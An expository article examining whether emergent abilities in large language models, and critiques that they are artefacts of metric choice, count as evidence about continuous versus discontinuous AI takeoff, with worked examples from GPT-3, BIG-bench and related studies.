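# Emergent abilities in language models as evidence about takeoff continuity

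## What emergent abilities and a continuous takeoff are

Emergent abilities are abilities that large language models have and smaller models of the same kind lack. The term spread after 2022, when researchers collected tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached some larger size, and then did well. The models' error at predicting text fell smoothly over the same range of sizes. This contrast is relevant to an older dispute about AI takeoff, the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Some people expect a continuous takeoff, which would follow the trend of earlier progress, and others expect a sudden jump. If individual abilities jump as models grow, perhaps AI as a whole could too.

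### Prediction, loss and scale

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, which is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token.

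loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, in this case 4, which is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Some papers call the loss "log-perplexity".

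The loss falls in a regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. The formula is usually a power law, such as L = E + A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, and E, A and α are constants fitted to existing models. Each tenfold increase in compute then shrinks the part of the loss above the floor E by the same proportion, about 11% if α is 0.05. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the most-cited paper on the subject, reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

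A downstream task is one used to test a trained model, such as adding numbers or answering exam questions, often with a few worked examples in the prompt. Scores on these tasks generally improve as the loss falls, but an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes progress on individual tasks as "more choppy". The loss curve can stay smooth even so, because the loss averages over every kind of text. If one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens drops by 2 (so that their probability rises about sevenfold), the overall loss falls by 0.0002, which is too little to see on the curve.

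### Rival senses of emergence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They infer that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In practice, "not present" means a score near chance, and the graph of score against scale stays flat up to some threshold and then climbs. Three-digit addition is a standard example. According to figures that *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats from a survey, a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, so these figures don't show how steeply accuracy rose between those two sizes.

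The threshold for an ability can vary. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data may lower it. It also depends on whether scale is measured in parameters or compute. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but took a similar amount of compute to train.

CSET observes that the formal definition of emergence includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, which most readers associate with the term and which Wei and colleagues plainly intended. Taken literally, the definition would cover the skills that a professional basketball player lacked at age five and gained gradually over many years. The claim about prediction is also narrower than it sounds, because it rules out only one method, extrapolating the same score from small models to large ones. A different measurement might give warning. On six of their tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the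 loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

The term "emergence" long predates language models. Its best-known slogan comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, which explains why large collections of particles need laws of their own. The essay describes a "shift from quantitative to qualitative differentiation" and explains it through broken symmetry, in which a large system can settle into a state that lacks the symmetry of the laws governing its parts. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, applied the idea to machine learning, and Wei and colleagues adapted from him their general notion of emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that follows from a quantitative change in the system. This definition doesn't require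 a steep curve. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, gives the example of a lump of gold, which is shiny even though a gold atom is not. McKenzie treats this kind of novelty as the defining feature of emergence and says that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for it.

Krakauer and colleagues, who come to the question from complexity science, set a stricter standard. For them a system shows emergence when its parts fall into a new organisation that permits a shorter description, and the shorter description still predicts what the system will do. Fluids are their model case. An engineer can predict a flow from mass and pressure without following any single molecule. They list five conditions, of which at least some must hold:

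- growth in the number of components produces a new internal organisation;
- the system passes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into such an organisation;
- the system itself exploits compressed representations;
- it discovers new basic elements with which to encode regularities;
- what it acquires on one task carries over to others.

Abruptness alone satisfies none of these. A program that works only once its author has written the final control loop goes from useless to useful in one step, and Krakauer and colleagues deny that this makes the improvement emergent. They also doubt the comparison with melting or boiling, because temperature is a single quantity while the "scale" of a language model combines vast numbers of interdependent parameters and tokens. The evidence they would accept is inside the network, and they cite as a candidate a study in which a sharp fall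 in test loss coincided with the appearance of a new internal representation of syntax.

Havlík (2025) takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. He argues that the models' abilities are emergent in the full sense because each is spread across the weights of the whole network and cannot be derived from the behaviour of single neurons. CSET makes a similar claim about neural networks in general, whose designers specify only a simple structure and a training algorithm. But if every ability of every network is emergent, emergence cannot distinguish smooth progress from a leap. For the takeoff question, the useful sense of emergence is the one shown in Wei and colleagues' graphs, where an ability is emergent if extrapolation from smaller models would have missed it. The stricter sense matters only because a reorganisation inside the network would be good evidence that a jump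 in a score reflects a change in the model.

### Continuous takeoff and discontinuity

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition based on economic growth instead. He called takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore still transform the economy within a few years, but with an intermediate stage before output doubles in a single year.

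*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from the forecasting project AI Impacts, applies the test to history. It reports two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, for which records are much sparser, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC and seems to coincide with the start of farming.

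The test measures the economy, so it can give a misleading answer about AI. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to this use of output, and a calculation in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates the problem. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, human output stays fixed, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total had grown from 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI output follows an unbroken exponential trend. The same is true if AI output quadruples each year, in which case total output grows by only about half in the four years beforehand.

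AI Impacts measures discontinuity more directly. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led one to expect. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. Chess programs had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. Much larger ones are rare. The updated version of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events in the history of technology that were robustly worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one interesting measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

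The size of a discontinuity depends on how one draws the earlier trend, which AI Impacts models as either a straight line or an exponential. If a quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years and then reaches 32 a year later, the last step is two doublings, or two years of progress on the exponential trend. On a straight line rising by about 2.3 a year, the same step equals about ten years of progress.

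Quantities that start at zero pose a more serious difficulty. Because their earlier rate of progress was zero, their first rise counts as infinitely many years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts treats such cases separately, as common and mostly uninteresting, such as the number of scooters of a given brand going from zero to one. An emergent ability looks very similar, because if every earlier model scored at chance, the score has no earlier rate of progress to compare the jump with. AI Impacts replies that an important new capacity should also show up in some broader measure with a longer record, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. An infinite jump on one benchmark therefore doesn't count as a discontinuity in AI progress unless some broader measure moves with it.

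A continuous takeoff is progress to superhuman AI without a step far larger than the preceding trend. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that this is not mathematical continuity, since even the most abrupt takeoff fits some unbroken curve. Continuous progress can also be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no gaps but is too steep to ski. It discusses Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will go from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Progress could become this fast if AI speeds up AI research, so that each advance comes a little sooner than the last. AI Impacts does not strictly count that as a discontinuity, however steep the curve becomes. A smooth takeoff may even reach superhuman AI at an earlier date than an abrupt one, as *“Slow”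 takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues, because developers use AI for AI research long before the end.

### What "sudden" can mean

Wei and colleagues' examples are steep in scale, meaning that the score climbs over a narrow range of model sizes. Their graphs have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples of compute, so an apparently sudden jump may cover a tenfold increase. An ability can also be steep in training steps, meaning that one network of fixed size acquires it in a short stretch of a single training run. Steepness in training steps doesn't by itself show how a larger network would compare with a smaller one at the end of training.

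Steepness in calendar time is how quickly an ability rises in the best systems that exist at each date. If the ability rises over a k-fold range of compute, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows g-fold a year, the rise takes ln k / ln g years. For example, a rise over a tenfold range takes about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year. If a developer skips training runs of intermediate size, the whole rise happens from one release to the next.

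Whether anyone foresaw a change is separate from whether it was abrupt, and it depends on the forecasters as well as the models. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to the second even though it is abrupt, while a gradual change can surprise people who weren't measuring it. CSET notes that asking a model to reason step by step can make it much better at mathematics without increasing its scale or training it further, so an ability can appear in an old model when someone thinks of the right prompt.

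### From emergent abilities to a discontinuous takeoff

The argument that emergent abilities point to a discontinuous takeoff depends on several claims. An ability must jump with scale. The jump must be in the model and not merely in the score, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can turn steady improvement into a sharp rise. The jump must also occur between successive frontier models, the most capable of their time. Most scaling graphs compare models of different sizes from one family, and the small ones may never have been at the frontier. If developers build models at scales between the start and end of the rise, they will see the ability partly developed.

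The jump must also be in abilities that matter for takeoff, such as carrying out AI research, rather than in ones like unscrambling the letters of a word. And it must equal many years of progress at the earlier rate, on a measure broad enough to have shown progress before the jump.

If the argument fails at any of these points, takeoff could still be discontinuous, because a leap could have some other cause, such as a new algorithm. The opposite argument, that smooth loss curves imply a smooth takeoff, assumes that small reductions in loss bring only small gains in what models can do. Reports of emergent abilities cast doubt on that assumption.

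## Benchmark scores across model sizes

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is an early account of how loss falls smoothly as models grow while some abilities appear abruptly. The researchers argued that developers can predict how far a larger model's loss will fall but not which tasks the model will be able to do. They compared this to the weather, which is easier to predict as a seasonal average than for a single day. Their three examples of abrupt abilities came from earlier papers.

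### Addition, exams and programs

The first example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained models of eight sizes and gave each the same 2,000 random sums. The prompt contained fifty worked examples, and only exact answers counted as correct. The compute figures below come from Wei and colleagues.

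| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80.4% |

Even the smallest model got 3 of the 2,000 sums right. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, with about fifty times the compute, got 18. A model with twice that compute got 168. The largest model used nearly fourteen times as much compute as that model and got about 1,600.

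Memorisation explains little of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 test problems and found only 17, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. Scores also depended on the prompt. With one worked example instead of fifty, the 13-billion-parameter model got 15.4% of the sums right, almost twice its score with fifty, while the largest model's score fell to 65.5%.

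Ganguli and colleagues' second example was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Guessing would score 25%. The remaining example was a group of Google models that write short programs. The share of programs that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. These two models are much closer in size than the two Gopher models, and the jump between them is much smaller.

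Many of GPT-3's other abilities grew gradually. When Brown and colleagues rotated the letters of a word and asked for the original, accuracy rose steadily from 5% to 38% across the eight model sizes, but none of the models could recover a word spelled backwards.

### BIG-bench and its two scores

BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks that a large group of researchers assembled in 2022, made it possible to ask how common each pattern was. Its creators scored the shape of each task's curve in two ways:

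linearity = ±(best score − worst score) / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = ±(best score − worst score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models, from smallest to largest, that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps from one model size to the next are 5, 10 and 70 points. Breakthroughness is the 85-point range divided by the median step of 10, or 8.5. Linearity divides the same range by the root mean square of the steps, which is more sensitive to the one large step, so it is only 2.1. If the models had climbed from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both measures would be 3. Both are negative when the worst score belongs to a larger model than the best score does.

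GPT-3's results on three-digit addition have a breakthroughness of about 320 and a linearity of 2.9, whereas eight evenly spaced results would have 7 for both. Leaving out the four smallest models, which could hardly add at all, lowers breakthroughness to 11, because the score depends as much on how little the weak models differ from one another as on how much the strong ones improve. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia and colleagues (2022) used both scores to select tasks for a study of the OPT model family. They found the scores insufficient for telling linear and breakthrough patterns apart and also checked the curves by hand.

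The BIG-bench paper reported that tasks on which models improved gradually tended to rely on knowledge or memorisation. Tasks with high "breakthroughness", meaning that scores rose suddenly once models reached a certain size, more often had several steps or a metric that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. Berti and colleagues name detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic as examples.

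Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand instead. Two of them looked at the curves for 210 BIG-bench tasks and agreed on which were emergent. Their lists contain 67 emergent tasks (about a third), 58 that improved smoothly and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these descriptions, in some cases because the test had too few questions.

The lists only partly support the idea that multi-step tasks are the ones where scores jump. Answering factual questions from Wikidata is on the smooth list, as expected, but so are several kinds of simple arithmetic. Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend among the categories with the largest share of emergent tasks, which included analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation and emotional understanding. The classification also depends on the details of the test. Wei and colleagues put the chemical-elements task on the smooth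 list despite its high breakthroughness. They list "cycled letters" among the tasks on which no model beat chance, although GPT-3 had improved steadily at unrotating letters when Brown and colleagues put a hundred examples in the prompt.

### Thresholds in five model families

The main graphs in Wei and colleagues' paper cover eight tasks and five families of models: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Four tasks came from BIG-bench: arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The other four were MMLU; Word in Context (described below); TruthfulQA, which uses questions that people often answer with common falsehoods; and a test in which models apply concepts such as compass directions to a text grid.

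The table gives the model at which some of these abilities appeared. The last column, calculated from the paper's list of models, compares that model's compute with the compute of the next smaller model in its family.

| Ability | First model clearly above chance | Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2 × 10²² | 2 |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA, 69 billion | 1 × 10²³ | 5 |
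| Concepts on a text grid | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 14 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 6 × 10²³ | 66 |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 |

LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do arithmetic, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. On MMLU, Gopher and Chinchilla improved most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics.

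Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it helped large models but had no effect on small ones or made them worse. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOPs or more. Wei suggests in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that small models cannot sustain a long chain of reasoning and confuse themselves. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, but helped models with around 100 billion.

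Some techniques needed far less scale. Training a model to write its working on a "scratchpad" helped with eight-digit addition starting at 40 million parameters, or 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The Word in Context result took about 28,000 times as much compute, and the other thresholds lie in between. This spread counts against reading the graphs as evidence of one general leap, because a developer who scaled up through the whole range would have seen the new abilities appear a few at a time.

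### Word in Context

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt did not help. Brown and colleagues noticed that the model was also weak at other comparisons, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suggested that its architecture might be a cause, because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right. Earlier research had found that bidirectional models, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, did better on some tasks, and Brown and colleagues proposed training one of GPT-3's size.

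Chinchilla, with nearly twice GPT-3's compute, also failed. PaLM processes text from left to right like GPT-3, and its 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, did no better. The 540-billion-parameter version scored well above chance. Both PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of size. The larger model's result shows that success did not require a change of architecture, though a bidirectional model might still have succeeded at a smaller size.

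The episode suggests that forecasters can't rely on a flat curve to show that larger models will also fail. Scores across GPT-3's eight sizes gave no sign that a larger model would gain the ability, and its developers had a sensible explanation for why it might not. Wei and colleagues therefore treated the BIG-bench tasks that no model could do as ones that future models might be able to do.

### How much the graphs can resolve

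A graph with few points can make a gradual rise look like a jump. Wei and colleagues list only four sizes each of Gopher and Chinchilla, and the second-largest model in each family had about 7 billion parameters. The largest model used about 43 times as much compute as the second-largest for Gopher, and 66 times as much for Chinchilla. The MMLU scores at the listed sizes would be the same whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily between those two models.

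Wei concedes that accuracy might rise smoothly if someone trained models of every size, but argues that scores would still be flat up to some point and that extrapolating from the flat part would miss the rise. The GPT-3 addition scores support him, since accuracy rose ninefold between two models whose compute differed by a factor of two. They are weaker evidence about the size of the jump, because most of the rise, from 8.4% to 80.4%, came between the two largest models, with no sizes in between.

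Others object to the logarithmic axis. Wei redrew the arithmetic graph with a linear axis and still found a sharp rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also argues, reasonably, that a logarithmic axis suits the data because developers scale models by multiples, as with PaLM's sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion.

Each point on a plot of benchmark score against model size usually comes from a single training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Near the size at which an ability appears, some copies learned it and others did not. A plot with one run per size can therefore show a jump, or miss one, by chance.

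Xia and colleagues tested the OPT models throughout training as well as at the end, which gave them more data points. On tasks where performance seemed to jump between finished models, it improved gradually during training, although individual scores fluctuated a lot. This suggests that some of the apparent jumps come from comparing only finished models.

The number of questions also limits what a test can detect. A model that can solve 1% of problems has a 37% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, so a hundredfold improvement from 0.01% to 1% may not show. GPT-3's addition test was large enough to record scores of a fraction of a percent, but BIG-bench's logical-arguments task had only 32 questions. On a 32-question test with two options per question, scores from guessing typically differ from 50% by about 9 percentage points, so a small real ability would be hard to distinguish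 from guessing. Researchers have since used larger tests, which can detect weaker abilities, to look for early signs of improvement.

An ability can appear at a smaller size in a better-trained model. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although PaLM used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training text, which contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, may be responsible, along with changes such as splitting numbers into single digits. Testing these explanations separately was too expensive. Instruction-following first appeared to need around 68 billion parameters, but another group soon obtained it in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

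### The same tasks in later models

The tasks that marked these thresholds no longer challenge the best models. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, solved 96.4% of GSM8K's school mathematics word problems and 93.7% of a set of programming problems. No 2022 model had beaten chance on BIG-bench's Python programming task. OpenAI's later o3 model correctly answered 87.7% of a set of doctoral-level science questions. By 2026 frontier models were well beyond this level, and the original eight tasks were no longer useful for comparing them.

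Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that looked for jumps in a much larger sample. It covered 1,186 openly available models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size, though some curves rose and fell in waves. But the sample mixed models with different designs and training data. If each family has a sharp threshold at its own size, pooling the families will produce a gradual curve, so the study does not rule out jumps within a family. It does suggest that progress would look less abrupt to someone following the whole field than to someone following one family.

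Small models now pass some of the old thresholds too. Alibaba reported a score of about 61% on MMLU for its Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, released in 2024. That matches the Gopher model with 280 billion parameters, which is nearly 190 times larger. Training compute fell by much less, because Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, while Gopher's largest model was trained on about 325 billion. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the small model took up to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, a little under a third of Gopher's total.

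## Re-scoring the same results with other metrics

A benchmark score depends on the rule for marking answers. If only exact answers count, a model that gets three of a sum's four digits right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that such rules can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If this explains the reported cases of emergent abilities, those cases are not evidence for a discontinuous takeoff.

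### Why exact match rises late

Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that a mistake on one token doesn't affect the others. For an answer of L tokens:

exact match ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability of getting a token right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
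|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average number of wrong tokens falls from five to two, but exact match gains only 11 points. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the average falls from two to 0.5, and exact match gains 49 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that the model acquired the ability above p = 0.8.

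Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scale with an illustrative power law. If the loss on each token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative, then p = exp(−loss) and

exact match ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

This curve is continuous, but on a logarithmic axis it stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs. The length of the answer, L, determines where the climb occurs. A one-token answer reaches 50% when the loss is 0.69, and a ten-token answer when the loss is 0.069. Length doesn't make the climb narrower, because going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold fall in the loss for any L. The steepness comes from α. The formula explains why small models appear unable to do a task, but a steep climb still requires the loss on the task's own tokens to fall quickly as models grow.

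Multiple-choice tests have no long answers, so jumps in their scores need a different explanation. The usual score gives one point if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and nothing otherwise. On a two-option question, raising the probability of the right option from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right one, only moves from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better). The average of the usual score over a whole test jumps if the right option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size.

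Schaeffer and colleagues add that short tests and too few large models also cause apparent jumps. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. In its slides on the paper, Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) points out that the argument also needs an underlying scaling law.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues queried four GPT-3 models through OpenAI's public interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Under exact match, the familiar jump appeared on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. On this measure, performance improved gradually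 with model size, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

Adding more test questions made very low accuracies detectable. On the larger tests, every model did better than chance, even under exact match, and each extra digit reduced accuracy by roughly the same factor.

This is good evidence that small models had some ability to do arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly, because four points reveal little about the shape of a curve. None of the models falls between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. The 13-billion-parameter model, where Brown and colleagues first saw a clear rise in three-digit addition, was not available.

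Berti and colleagues argue that the edit-distance curves in the same graphs are irregular for multiplication answers of one, three and four digits and for addition answers of four and five digits. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph for the larger tests, because it gives a rise from 10% to 100% the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. Accuracy on the longer answers rose from below 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model, and they see no reason not to call that a jump.

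A logarithmic axis shows whether small models score above zero, while a linear axis shows how much the largest model gained. Berti and colleagues are right that Schaeffer and colleagues matched their formula to the data by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. But Berti and colleagues' claim about bends has the same weakness, since it also relies on four models and their redrawn graphs have no error bars.

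### Which metrics show jumps

The outputs of most other model families were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real change in a model should show up under any reasonable metric. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, as measured by the breakthroughness score. Wei's hand-made list of emergent tasks included only 4 metrics, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

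The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all of them do, nearly all emergent tasks will too. Schaeffer and colleagues answer part of this objection by noting that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps did not appear under the other scores. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few of the roughly 88,000 combinations may look like jumps through noise alone.

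The result also depends on the threshold for emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100, according to Berti and colleagues, who argue that values between 20 and 100 might also reasonably qualify.

Google's LaMDA was an exception to the lack of data because BIG-bench includes its outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues chose four tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump under the multiple-choice score, and the jumps disappeared when they re-scored the tasks with the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count only three successes because, in their view, one of the tasks, matching Swahili proverbs to English ones, had shown no jump to begin with.

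### Jumps made on purpose

If metrics can create emergent abilities, researchers should be able to produce one in models where nobody had reported abrupt changes with size. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image-processing networks.

The researchers first trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this share stayed near zero in small networks and rose steeply in larger ones. Networks that classify handwritten characters produced similar curves when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

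These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but not whether the published jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his coauthors were more cautious. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and said they had not shown that language models cannot have such abilities.

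Later summaries sometimes omit the qualification. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes token probabilities as following a smooth, predictable power law even when accuracy jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues had only assumed such a law, to illustrate their argument.

### Loss that improves before accuracy

Before the 2023 paper, researchers already suspected that the choice of metric could make progress look sudden. The BIG-bench team had seen the log-probability of correct answers improve smoothly on tasks where accuracy jumped, and Schaeffer and colleagues credit them with raising the question. Wei and colleagues had warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence".

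Wei and colleagues saw the loss improve while scores stayed flat on six tasks from BIG-bench. LaMDA models with up to about 27 billion parameters scored near chance on these tasks, but the researchers concluded that the models were improving in a way that the scores did not show.

However, the loss was not always smooth. On the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, Wei and colleagues saw an "elbow" in the loss curve at the model size where the score began to rise. Wei later pointed to transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. A kink in the loss is stronger evidence of a change in the model than a jump in exact match, because the loss has no threshold that the model must reach before improvement shows.

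On the three multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave higher average log-probabilities to both the right and the wrong answers. This can happen even though the options' probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99. Its average loss, or negative log-probability, is 2.31 on both the right option and the wrong one. If it instead gives the random pick 0.6, both averages fall to 0.71. The model is less overconfident but no better at choosing. In LaMDA, accuracy rose at the model size where the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separated. Loss on correct answers can therefore fall smoothly with size even if only the larger models can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

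Wei and colleagues also re-scored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of the correct text appears in the answer, and still found jumps. Berti and colleagues cite modified arithmetic, chemical elements, French-to-English translation and phonetic transliteration as tasks where a jump remains with partial credit.

These metrics are a poor test of the critique, though, because their scores can also change sharply as a model gradually improves. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, and a model that gets each word right half the time gets four in a row right only about 6% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer scores zero on basic BLEU because it contains no run of four. In their simulations, ROUGE scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. The jump in translation,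 which Steinhardt had measured with BLEU, could therefore be an effect of the metric, but this cannot explain the kink in the transliteration loss.

In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) found no jump under either kind of score. They tested four CodeGen models, with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, translating code and describing changes to a program. But in their worked example for bug fixing, the four models' exact-match scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1%, so the models may have been too small to show the ability.

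### Partial credit and the ability in question

Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under softer metrics but argues that they still matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would be a poor measure of whether the model can add.

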